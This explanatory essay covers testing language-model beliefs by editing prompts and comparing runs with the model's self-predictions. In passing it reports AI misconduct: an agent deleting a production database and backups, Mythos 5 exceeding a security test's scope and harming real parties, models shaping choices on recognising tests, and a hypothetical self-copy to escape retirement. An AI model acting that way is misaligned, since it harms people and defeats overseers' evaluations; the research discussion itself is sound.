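# Counterfactual self-prediction as a test of what a language model believes

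## The test and how it works

Counterfactual self-prediction is a method for investigating what a language model believes. An experimenter changes one piece of information given to the model, runs it again and records whether its choice changes. Separately, the experimenter describes the changed situation to the model and asks what it would do. The runs provide evidence about belief because a system that believes something should act differently if it learns the opposite. The model's answers are primarily evidence about whether it can predict its own behavior, and how much that ability has to do with belief is disputed.

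### Running one model many times

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words, averaging about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on additional data and turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. When it produces an answer, the model can use only its weights and its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's message, any accompanying documents, and the text the model has produced so far. The model usually samples each token at random from the candidates in proportion to their probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls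 how random the sampling is.

Using a language model does not alter its weights, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) note in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model retains nothing from one chat session to the next. Each run therefore starts from the same state. An experimenter can run the model thirty times on a page and thirty times on the same page with one line changed, then compare how often it responds in a given way. Nobody could run this experiment on a person, because someone who has heard that a backup failed cannot go back to not having heard it. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information from outside and turns its text into actions such as running a command. Some scaffolds keep a memory between sessions, so the experimenter has to reset that memory before each run.

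Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran an experiment of this kind on a mistake by Google's Gemma-3-27B. The model was explaining an animation script that contained a function called randomNum, with inputs named max and min. It claimed that the function returns numbers from 2 to 9 when given 10 and 2. The correct range is 2 to 11, and Gemma misstated it in 26 of 30 runs. When the pipeline renamed the inputs a and b and left the arithmetic alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs, so the names had been misleading the model. The renamed version is an edited prompt, which is the original prompt with a single observation manipulated and, ideally, nothing else changed.

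Editing a parameter name identifies a cause of the model's behaviour, but the name is not something a model could believe or disbelieve. To test for a belief, the experimenter has to vary whether the model has observed that some proposition is true.

### Belief as a pattern of action

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a purely behavioural definition of belief. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. The belief is true if the proposition is true, and false otherwise.

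They illustrate the definition with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees that move and then decides whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 if it isn't attacked, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

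If the defender always defends, the attacker learns nothing from seeing a defence. Staying away then earns the attacker 0.9 on average and attacking earns it 0.1, so it stays away. Its policy is to attack only a defender that retreats. Against that policy, a weak defender gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. A strong defender gets 3 by defending and has no reason to do anything else. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

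Now suppose the defender is weak. It defends, and the attacker stays away. The attacker would also have stayed away if it had seen that the defender was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. Both parts of the definition hold, so the attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong. Without the requirement that it would have acted differently, an attacker that never attacks would also count as believing that every defender is strong. No observation would change what that attacker does, so it has no belief about the defender's strength.

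The other player, the defender, defends whatever its type. Under the definition, a weak defender therefore does not count as believing that it is weak, even though it has seen its own type. It is debatable whether this odd result is a fault in the definition or an acceptable consequence of tying belief to action.

Sahbane and colleagues could check their conditions by going through every possible setting of the game, because there are only a few. No one can do that with a language model, but one can write the observation into the prompt and see what the model does.

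### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent is told to free disk space on a company's server. It reads a log that mentions a nightly backup job but does not record whether the job ran, and in 27 of 30 runs it deletes a set of old files. (Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar real mistake, in which an agent wiped out a small company's production database and its backups in April 2026.) The experimenter next prepares two edited prompts, one with an added log line recording that the backup ran and the other with a line recording that it failed. The experimenter then describes each of the three situations to the model in a fresh context that contains none of the earlier runs, and asks how often it would delete the files.

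| What the log records about the backup | Runs in which the agent deletes | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A nightly job, outcome not recorded | 27 of 30 (90%) | 90% |
| The job ran | 29 of 30 (97%) | 95% |
| The job failed | 2 of 30 (7%) | 40% |

The middle column shows the measured behaviour, which is all that the definition of belief needs. The agent deletes in 29 of 30 runs when it learns that the backup ran, but in only 2 of 30 when it learns that the backup failed, so its choice depends on whether the backup ran. With the original log, which doesn't report whether the backup ran, it deletes in 27 of 30 runs. Going from that log to the failure log therefore also produces a flip, a change in the agent's usual choice. The difference between 27 and 29 could easily be chance. If the four runs without a deletion had fallen at random between those two conditions, they would have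 split at least as unevenly as three to one about six times in ten. So the agent acts as though it had seen the backup succeed, and would act otherwise had it seen the backup fail. By the behavioural criterion it believes that the backup ran, though the log did not show this.

Deletions did not drop with the success log. This is also evidence against the explanation that any line about a backup's outcome makes the agent cautious by raising the possibility of data loss.

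If the agent had deleted in 28 of 30 runs after reading that the backup had failed, its behaviour would have shown indifference to the backup rather than a belief about whether it had run. If it had deleted in 15 of 30 runs with the original log, its behaviour would have matched neither informed condition and would have been hard to describe under a definition that allows only belief or no belief. The actual rates also don't measure how sure the agent is, because an agent that thought the backup 80% likely to have run might delete as often as one that had no doubt.

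The right-hand column holds the self-predictions, the model's statements about what it would do in situations it is not in. Two of them are almost exact. The one for the failed backup is 33 points too high, which makes the model look much more reckless than it is. That prediction is still on the correct side of one half, so the model predicts the flip but badly underestimates its size. It predicts a drop of 55 points between the success log and the failure log, and the real drop is 90.

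The predictions show that the model can report, at least roughly, which fact its choice depends on. They don't add to the evidence that the agent believes the backup ran, which the runs had already provided. They would matter more if there were no runs. An experimenter with only the right-hand column would see that 90% is close to 95% and far from 40%, and would reach the correct conclusion about the belief, but with too little confidence.

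### Three separate questions

Discussions of such results tend to conflate three questions: whether the behaviour shows a belief, whether the model knows how it would behave, and whether it knows this in a way that an equally well-informed observer could not.

A system can meet the behavioural criterion for having a belief without knowing anything about itself. The attacker in the war game, for example, is a rule for responding to one signal and cannot describe its own policy. A model can also predict its own behaviour without that behaviour revealing a belief. It might predict with perfect accuracy that it will delete the files whatever the log contains, in which case its behaviour reveals no belief about the backup.

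Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a model has special access to itself. A system administrator who saw the three logs would guess that a sensible agent stops deleting when the backup has failed, even without knowing this particular agent. If the administrator guessed 10%, that would be more accurate than the model's own prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found a similar result across nine behavioural evaluations. Models that saw the exact test items predicted their own rates with a correlation of 0.24, and did no worse, at 0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general".

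In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider cannot use. They asked a model about some property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as whether the answer would be an even number, and checked its prediction against the answer it gave to that prompt in a separate context. Then they trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. If the second model does as well, the results show that the first model's behaviour is predictable and that the first model can predict it, but not that it has privileged access.

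### Why ask, when one could look

Binder and colleagues concede that anyone who wants to know what a model does in a situation could simply run it in that situation, and Karvonen and colleagues concede the same about their own prediction task. In the backup example, the situation is easy to run, so the predictions mainly serve to check the model's self-knowledge. Asking the model for a prediction becomes useful in practice when the situation is hard to run.

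Testing a model's behaviour directly is often impractical. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioural evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks with tools and several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. Direct testing is also sometimes dangerous. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

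Some situations also cannot be staged reliably, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's automated audit of the later Mythos 5.2 scored each transcript for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached the level at which readings of the model's internal states tied that awareness to a concrete choice. An experimenter who builds a fake company to learn what such a model would do with real power over a real one cannot be confident in the result. A hypothetical question does not depend on fooling the model, but the answer may not match what the model would do in earnest.

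Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give a good reason to doubt that a model's answer to a questionnaire would match its behavior. In one of their examples, a model is told that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. An agent in that position would receive lunch plans, fire-safety documents and file listings, with the replacement mentioned in passing in a cheerful email about a new version. They argue that safety questionnaires nonetheless rely on strong assumptions about models' ability and tendency to report what they would do. People therefore already rely on self-predictions, and comparing those predictions with runs, where runs are feasible, is a way to find out whether they should.

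The other reason for asking is that one cannot identify lying or deception without some view of what the speaker believes. Under the untruthfulness condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar must believe her statement to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how hard this condition is to apply to language models. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt telling it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. An observer who knows that the model is Gemini might label its answers lies. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the prompt had changed what the model believed about its own identity, in which case the answers were false but honest. For the related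 problem of judging whether a deceptive act is strategic or only a conditioned reflex, they recommend placing the model in closely related counterfactual scenarios, trying to change what it believes and measuring how its actions change. The middle column of the table records a measurement of this kind. But Smith and colleagues warn that such scenarios are hard to use for establishing what a language model believes, because a changed prompt may alter the model's beliefs, set it role-playing or give it a reason to mislead, and an observer has trouble telling which.

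The Mythos 5 incident also raised the question of what a model believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the episode in simulated replications. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning and its answers therefore conflicted on whether the targets were real. The behavioural criterion also requires comparing runs in which the model has clear evidence that the targets are real with runs in which it has clear evidence that they are not. If it attacked equally often in both, its behaviour would show no belief on the matter, and a mistake about whether the targets were real could not explain the attacks.

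## What would count as a belief

Whether such a comparison would show what Mythos 5 believed about its targets depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Belief as a set of dispositions

On dispositional accounts, believing something consists in having the right dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when hit. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a tradition in decision theory, going back to Frank Ramsey's work of 1926, of inferring people's beliefs and desires from their preferences. In their simplest example, someone chooses between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Since the prize is the same, a person who picks the bet on P presumably thinks P is more likely.

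The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a broader account in a blog post, *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), where he holds that to believe something is to match a "dispositional stereotype" closely enough. His example in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Other things being equal, someone who believes this says so, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them and thinks less of a friend who puts them on. Other things are not always equal, since a person who wanted to repel a suitor might wear plaid dungarees because she finds them hideous. On this account, if a person matches the stereotype, nothing else about her brain or internal architecture affects whether she has the belief, and the same is true of being an extravert.

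Schwitzgebel's stereotype includes conscious experiences, which language models may not have. He therefore introduces belief*, which leaves experience out. A model believes* that P if it consistently says so when asked directly, often brings P up where it is relevant, rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it, commonly draws P's obvious consequences where they matter, and keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence against P. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then counted through the atomic numbers and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought such models probably had no belief* about this, though they did much better on facts like Paris being the capital of France.

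On this account, a flip is part of the belief. An agent that deletes the files after reading the original log, but would keep them after reading that the backup failed, has one of the many tendencies that make up the belief that the backup ran. Other tendencies include telling the operator that the files are recoverable and seeing no need to make another copy first. If the agent deletes the files but warns the operator that they may be gone for good, it is an in-between case. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2017) argues that to fully believe a proposition, one must act on it as well as endorse it. By that standard, Mythos 5's statements that an attack would harm real people do not show that it believed this.

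Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's additions fail to revive dispositionalism. For the backup agent, much of the dispute is about whether the belief explains the deletion or merely summarises it. Schwitzgebel replies that dispositions do explain things, since we can say a glass broke because it was fragile.

### Belief as what best predicts behaviour

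Interpretationists start from an observer trying to predict the system. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that one can call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief, but the reasoning that predicts the animal's behaviour from it will still be the ordinary logic of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a more exact version from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

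This risks attributing beliefs to too many things, since one can predict a thermometer by supposing that it believes the room is warm. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett avoids this problem by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A forum essay, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that language models meet this condition, because knowing that a model consists of graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone prompt it.

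For an interpretationist, a flip confirms a prediction. If the agent believes that the backup ran and wants to keep the company's data, it should delete after the original log and the success log and hold back after the failure log. But a much simpler hypothesis, that the agent deletes unless it sees the word "failed", predicts the same three results without attributing any beliefs to the agent. The experimenter can separate the two hypotheses by recording the failure as an error code, which should stop only an agent that understands the code, or by adding an unrelated failed login, which should stop only an agent that reacts to the word. Until the experimenter has run such a test, one flip gives an interpretationist little reason to attribute beliefs to the agent.

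The assumption of rationality is also a problem. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the probabilities a next-word predictor states are bound to be incoherent, so someone could construct a set of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on overall. I think this rules out perfect rationality but not belief, since the definition requires only that the hypothesis predict well enough, and people are incoherent too.

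Smolin and Wilder found that one inferred degree of belief predicts the most capable models' answers to many different prompts. Earlier models were worse candidates for having beliefs. Hase and colleagues found that models with about 100 million parameters gave consistent answers to paraphrases of the same question less than 70% of the time.

### Belief as an internal marker of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein instead look inside the model for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses when generating text. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small separate program that uses the numbers the network computes while processing a sentence to predict whether the model holds the sentence true.

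"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets four conditions for counting a model's internal representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires that the true-or-false verdicts decoded from the representation be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires that the verdicts be consistent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its verdict. Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the representation in producing its output.

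The conditions have to be met together. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier took probes that had scored over 80% on common facts and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence doesn't identify belief by itself either, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also give largely coherent verdicts.

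If the agent's choice flips when the log is edited, that is mostly evidence about use, meaning whether the model acts on the representation. The more direct test of use is to change the candidate representation inside the network from true to false and see whether the answers get worse. Editing the log changes only the model's input, so a flip shows that the information matters but not which internal state carried it. Log edits can still expose a bad probe. A probe for "the backup ran" should give opposite results after the success log and the failure log. If the agent's choice flips but the probe's result doesn't, the agent isn't acting on whatever the probe measures.

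Herrmann and Levinstein turned to the network's internals partly because language models gave them so little behaviour to study. They wrote in 2024 that models only output text and do no long-term planning, but this argument is weaker now that agents run commands and carry out long tasks. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues, by contrast, that claims about beliefs in a network's internals need support from behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

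### Doubts about the whole idea

Herrmann and Levinstein discuss an objection from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. If he is right, a flip in the model's answer shows only that a different text gets a different continuation.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth, at least in some areas, because doing so helped them reproduce. A network that learns to predict text might track the truth for a similar reason. This reply shows that a model could have beliefs, but not that any model does. Shanahan's remark also concerns the bare model. An agent in a scaffold can delete real files, and its behaviour may or may not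 fit the facts about whether anyone can recover them.

### One choice, several explanations

The behavioural criterion is closest to the dispositional and interpretationist accounts, but a single decision can satisfy it, which makes it much less demanding than either and causes most of its difficulties.

Actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. Suppose the agent in the backup example reads the original log and concludes that the backup probably failed, but cares only about avoiding blame. It deletes the files because no record shows that it knew of any danger. It would also delete them after reading the success log, but not after reading the failure log, because then the deletion would look negligent. An agent that believed the backup had run and wanted to protect the data would make the same three choices. The criterion therefore credits both agents with the belief that the backup ran,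 even though the first agent believes it probably failed.

More runs can separate these two. The experimenter could add to every prompt that nobody will ever learn what the agent read. The blame-averse agent should then delete even after reading the failure log, while the protective one should still hold back. Someone could always invent a stranger desire to fit the new results, but each addition makes the rival explanation more contrived.

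This problem is milder for animals. Smith and colleagues point out that an observer can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and so work back from its actions to its beliefs. Researchers still dispute what drives a language model has, if any. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, raises the same problem about conversation, since people ask and answer questions for reasons and it is unclear which beliefs and desires could give a chatbot such reasons. Ramsey's equal-prize bets avoid the problem in people by keeping the desire constant, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't receive the dollar prize and might not want it.

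An experimenter can test the desire directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as intended if the model changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. For example, a user reports a heart attack and the model says to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way and the model switches to recommending aspirin, it had intended to get an ambulance called. In the backup case, the experimenter could likewise tell the agent that a colleague has already freed enough disk space. If the agent then stops deleting, it had been deleting to free space.

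The edit can also change a model's goals. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), models divided money in simple allocation games. Most favoured equal splits, but framing changes such as hiding the social context reliably pushed them towards maximising their own payoff. A log line that recasts a routine clean-up as an emergency might also change a model's goals, and the resulting flip would then be weak evidence of what the model believes about the backup.

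### Beliefs that make no difference to the choice

The disk-cleaning agent presumably has some view about the capital of France, but no observation about France would change which files it deletes. Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, which Schwitzgebel mentions, are a more extreme case, because they have experiences and thoughts about the weather but cannot act on them at all. Schwitzgebel thinks people will still readily ascribe beliefs to a creature whose inaction has an excuse such as paralysis.

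A natural reply is that when a decision doesn't flip, this shows only that the proposition doesn't matter to that decision, and the agent may still believe it. The experimenter can construct another decision that does depend on the proposition, such as booking travel to the French parliament. This works for most ordinary facts, but less well for beliefs about the agent's present situation, because posing a new decision may change that situation. It doesn't work at all for the Weather Watchers, so anyone who credits them with beliefs should treat the behavioural criterion as a test for some beliefs and not as a definition of belief.

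### Degrees of belief

Suppose one agent is 60% sure the backup ran and another is 99% sure. Deleting gains G if the backup ran and loses L if it didn't. For an agent with credence p that the backup ran, deleting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and both agents delete. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9 and only the second agent deletes.

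At these higher stakes, the agent with a credence of 0.6 that the backup ran keeps the files. It would also keep them if it had seen that the backup failed, and would delete them if it had seen that the backup ran. The criterion therefore gives the strange result that the agent believes the backup failed, even though it thinks this less likely than not.

The best response here is to treat belief as a matter of degree. The experimenter can raise the possible loss until the agent stops deleting, then estimate its credence from the point where it switches. Smolin and Wilder vary the stakes in this way with stated bets and thresholds. The experimenter can learn only which side of one threshold the agent's credence is on from a single flip, and even that requires knowing roughly how much the agent minds losing the files.

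### Being told is not observing

The criterion concerns what an agent would do if it had observed something, but an edited prompt usually contains a sentence reporting it. The model may not trust that sentence, or may go along with it without believing it.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, give the example of a prompt stating that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York. In their illustration, the model begins with its own knowledge, notes the user's claim and finally answers New York. The changed answer looks more like deference than a new belief about France. The researchers varied the credibility of such claims, attributing some to Encyclopaedia Britannica and others to an anonymous Reddit post. In other prompts, they told the model to trust its own knowledge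 or to treat the user as absolutely authoritative.

They also tried to measure the competing beliefs inside Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They took internal states from each model's reasoning, inserted them into a separate run with a neutral prompt, and checked how often the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The manipulations shifted this balance, the balance predicted the final answer, and strengthening one candidate internally changed the answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of attempts. However, the measure detects the idea of New York, which would also be present in a model that was about to give that answer just to humour the user.

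A better way to tell belief from compliance is to check whether the model also accepts what follows from the claim. A model that really believed New York was the capital of France should also expect to find the French parliament there. One that was only complying would probably give the requested answer without changing its others. The experimenter could check whether the backup agent also starts a new backup after reading that the last one failed. If a failure report from a dubious source produces no flip, the model may distrust the report, so the experimenter should try a source that the model has reason to trust before concluding that the backup doesn't matter to it.

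### Tests that change what they test

Testing for a disposition can create or remove it. The standard example, from the philosopher C. B. Martin, is a dead wire connected to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Touching the wire would produce a current, even though it is dead until then. Philosophers call cases like this finkish. In a masked case, the disposition is present throughout, but something stops it from showing, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

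Both could happen in the backup test. The agent might delete the files in the original run without considering backups, and think of them in the edited run only because it read the failure log. The edit would then have created the concern that caused the flip. A dispositionalist might still say that the agent had taken the backup for granted, as people believe a floor will hold them without thinking about it. A representationalist would want to find some trace of that assumption in the original run. Masking could occur if the failure log made the agent suspect a test and act unusually cautiously. It would then leave the files alone whether or not it cared about the backup.

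David Lewis handled the finkish cases by asking what would happen if the object kept the internal property that underlies its disposition. The dead wire would carry no current when touched if it stayed as it is. Editing a prompt leaves a language model's weights unchanged but changes the text in its context, and the model's dispositions depend on both. So the test seems to meet Lewis's condition if the believer is the weights alone, but not if the believer is the weights together with a particular text.

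### Who holds the belief

The weights alone can hardly believe that a particular company's backup ran last night, since training ended before that log existed. At most they contain general assumptions, such as that nightly jobs usually run. The specific belief seems to belong to an instance, meaning the weights together with the text in one context. On that view, each of the 30 runs with the original log counts as a separate believer, and the three that kept the files may have believed something different from the other 27.

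Smolin and Wilder tested how far instances of one model diverge. They gave Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 cases from three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they had the model reason about the unknown fact in five separate runs, then asked it for a probability several times from the end of each run. Which run the model was continuing typically explained about half of the variation in its answers to the same case. Answers from one instance still helped predict the decisions of another, but answers from the same instance generally did better. So a good deal of what these models appear to believe comes from their weights, and much of the rest comes from the reasoning in a particular run.

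This affects how to run the test. Starting again with an edited log compares different instances of the same model. To find out what one instance would have done, the experimenter has to keep its reasoning up to some point and add the new observation there. The two procedures can give different results if the instance has already come to assume that the backup is fine.

The believer might also be a persona, a character that the model plays. Ward and colleagues define a character by scores on behavioural measures such as truthfulness, and call a model a consistent character to the extent that its behaviour matches those scores. They found that in some contexts a model's truthfulness and harmfulness stay roughly constant over a conversation, while in others they reflect how the model has behaved so far, so a persona can change partway through a run.

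Smith and colleagues discuss a scenario from an honesty test in which the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures the President that every document is safe and describes itself standing stiffly upright. If the believer is the character, the agent knows about the breach and is lying. If the believer is the instance of Gemini, it may just be writing fiction and have no belief about any breach. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and treats people's interactions with chatbots in general as a kind of make-believe.

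Smith and colleagues found that telling Gemini it could stop role-playing almost always brought it out of characters like the guard, but its belief that it was Qwen was much harder to shift. An experimenter can test a flip the same way, by inviting the model to drop its role and then repeating the original and edited prompts. If the flip disappears, the belief belonged at most to the character.

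## Changing what the model observes

The kind of edit an experimenter makes to the prompt limits what a flip between two sets of runs can show. The failure line in the backup example is an insertion. An inserted statement can be false, since the experimenter can log a failure that never happened. Inserting a statement in one prompt and its opposite in another gives the comparison that the behavioural criterion requires.

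Removing a fact is less informative than reversing it, because the model may still assume the fact is true. If the experimenter deletes the line recording a successful backup from the log, the agent's deletion rate falls only from 97% to 90%. The drop is small because the agent assumes the backup ran, not because backups hardly affect its decision. If a fact has no obvious opposite, such as a job applicant's race, the experimenter can swap one value for another.

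### Restarting an agent partway through

An agent may take dozens of steps before it reaches the decision of interest. Rerunning the whole task for every edit takes a lot of compute, and the runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore uses "counterfactual replay", in which the experimenter keeps the record of a run up to one decision, changes only what the model sees at that decision, and samples the model's next action several times for each version.

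*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies a similar method to search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned and lets the agent continue with the other nine. Because everything before the deletion is identical, the paper attributes any later change in the agent's behavior to the missing document. That inference requires repeated replays, because two replays of an unedited record can also differ.

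*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) lists five ways to intervene on an agent's run: resampling a step, forcing an action, forcing an observation, changing the context, and changing the agent's policy. A test of belief mostly needs forced observations. For example, the agent opens the log as before, but the file now contains the failure line. The paper avoids removing whole steps because that puts the agent in a situation unlike any it would normally meet. If the step of reading the log were removed, the agent might later cite a log it never opened.

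An edit can also change the agent's next action without changing what it eventually does. After reading that the backup failed, the agent might make a new backup and then delete the files anyway. An experimenter who samples only the next action will record a flip, while one who lets the agent finish will not, so it is best to decide beforehand whether the next action or the final outcome counts as the choice.

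The right step to restart from can be hard to identify. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated an agent's chance of success at successive steps by continuing the run many times from each one. On one bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the estimate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when the agent ran an innocuous-looking file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Older language models that were asked to find the decisive step by reading such transcripts tended to pick the bad fix or the failing test that came later. For a belief test, the edit should come before the agent has settled on an interpretation, because a later edit tests whether the agent will change its mind.

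### How many runs, and what counts as a flip

Thirty runs of a prompt give only a rough estimate of a rate. If the true rate is near one half, the measured rate will fall within about 18 points of it 19 times in 20, and the measured difference between two such rates will fall within about 25 points of the true difference equally often. With eight runs of each prompt, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 50 points. Small batches are still useful when pooled. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* also reports eight fresh runs from each of 30 restart points. Eight runs are too few to estimate the success rate from any one restart point precisely, but the 240 runs together succeeded 39% of the time, with a 95% interval from 33% to 45%.

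Unanimous results can also mislead. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that a targeted edit changed all 13 decisions in one group to halting a deployment, but notes that 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 77%.

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. Edits in between get neither label. The size of the change matters because a flip, which is a change in the model's usual answer, doesn't reliably indicate an effect. A move from 52% to 48% is a flip but means almost nothing, while a drop from 99% to 55% is clearly an effect even though the usual answer stays the same.

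The gap between the thresholds reduces the chance of mistaking noise for an effect. With 30 runs of each prompt and a true rate near one half, an edit with no effect would appear to move the rate by more than 15 points about one time in four, but almost never by 50. However, the gap also means that the test ignores moderate effects, which may be what one should expect from an agent that was unsure to begin with.

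### Not knowing, and imagining not knowing

When the answer is a single word, the experimenter can read the probability the model gives to each word instead of sampling answers. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this to test whether a model can work out what it would have decided without a piece of information. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

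Each of the 65 scenarios requires a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion, and yes is always the favourable answer. Writing each scenario for every combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The model's answers to these are the blinded answers, which it gives without ever having been told the person's race or gender.

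Christian and Mazor scored each answer by the log odds of yes against no, measured in logits. A score of 0 means that both answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7. Adding race and gender moved the score by an average of 1.34 logits for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, in one direction or the other. If yes and no were equally likely without that information, a shift of 1.34 logits towards yes would raise the chance of a yes from 50% to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. But a large shift doesn't always change the answer. A model that is 99.9% likely to say yes will still say yes more than 95% of the time after a shift of 3.85 logits towards no.

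Some of that change might have come from the extra words rather than from who the person was. But the race and gender in a prompt also helped predict the score, so both models systematically favored some groups.

Both models were then given three instructions meant to remove this bias. One told the model not to discriminate, another told it to ignore race and gender, and the third asked what it would have decided had it not known them. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and their answers moved further, on average, from the blinded ones.

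| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B: gap from blinded answer (logits) | GPT-4.1: gap from blinded answer (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The question what it would have decided had it not known | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The redacted scenario as well, and a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

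The question about not knowing, which requires a self-prediction, produced the worst results. A gap of 9.24 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 10,000. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

Only part of the gap is bias towards one group or another. Qwen became much more likely to say yes to everyone when asked this question, and some of that may be a reaction to the wording. A useful control would be to ask what the model would have decided had it not known something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. If the answers changed as much, the wording would explain most of the change.

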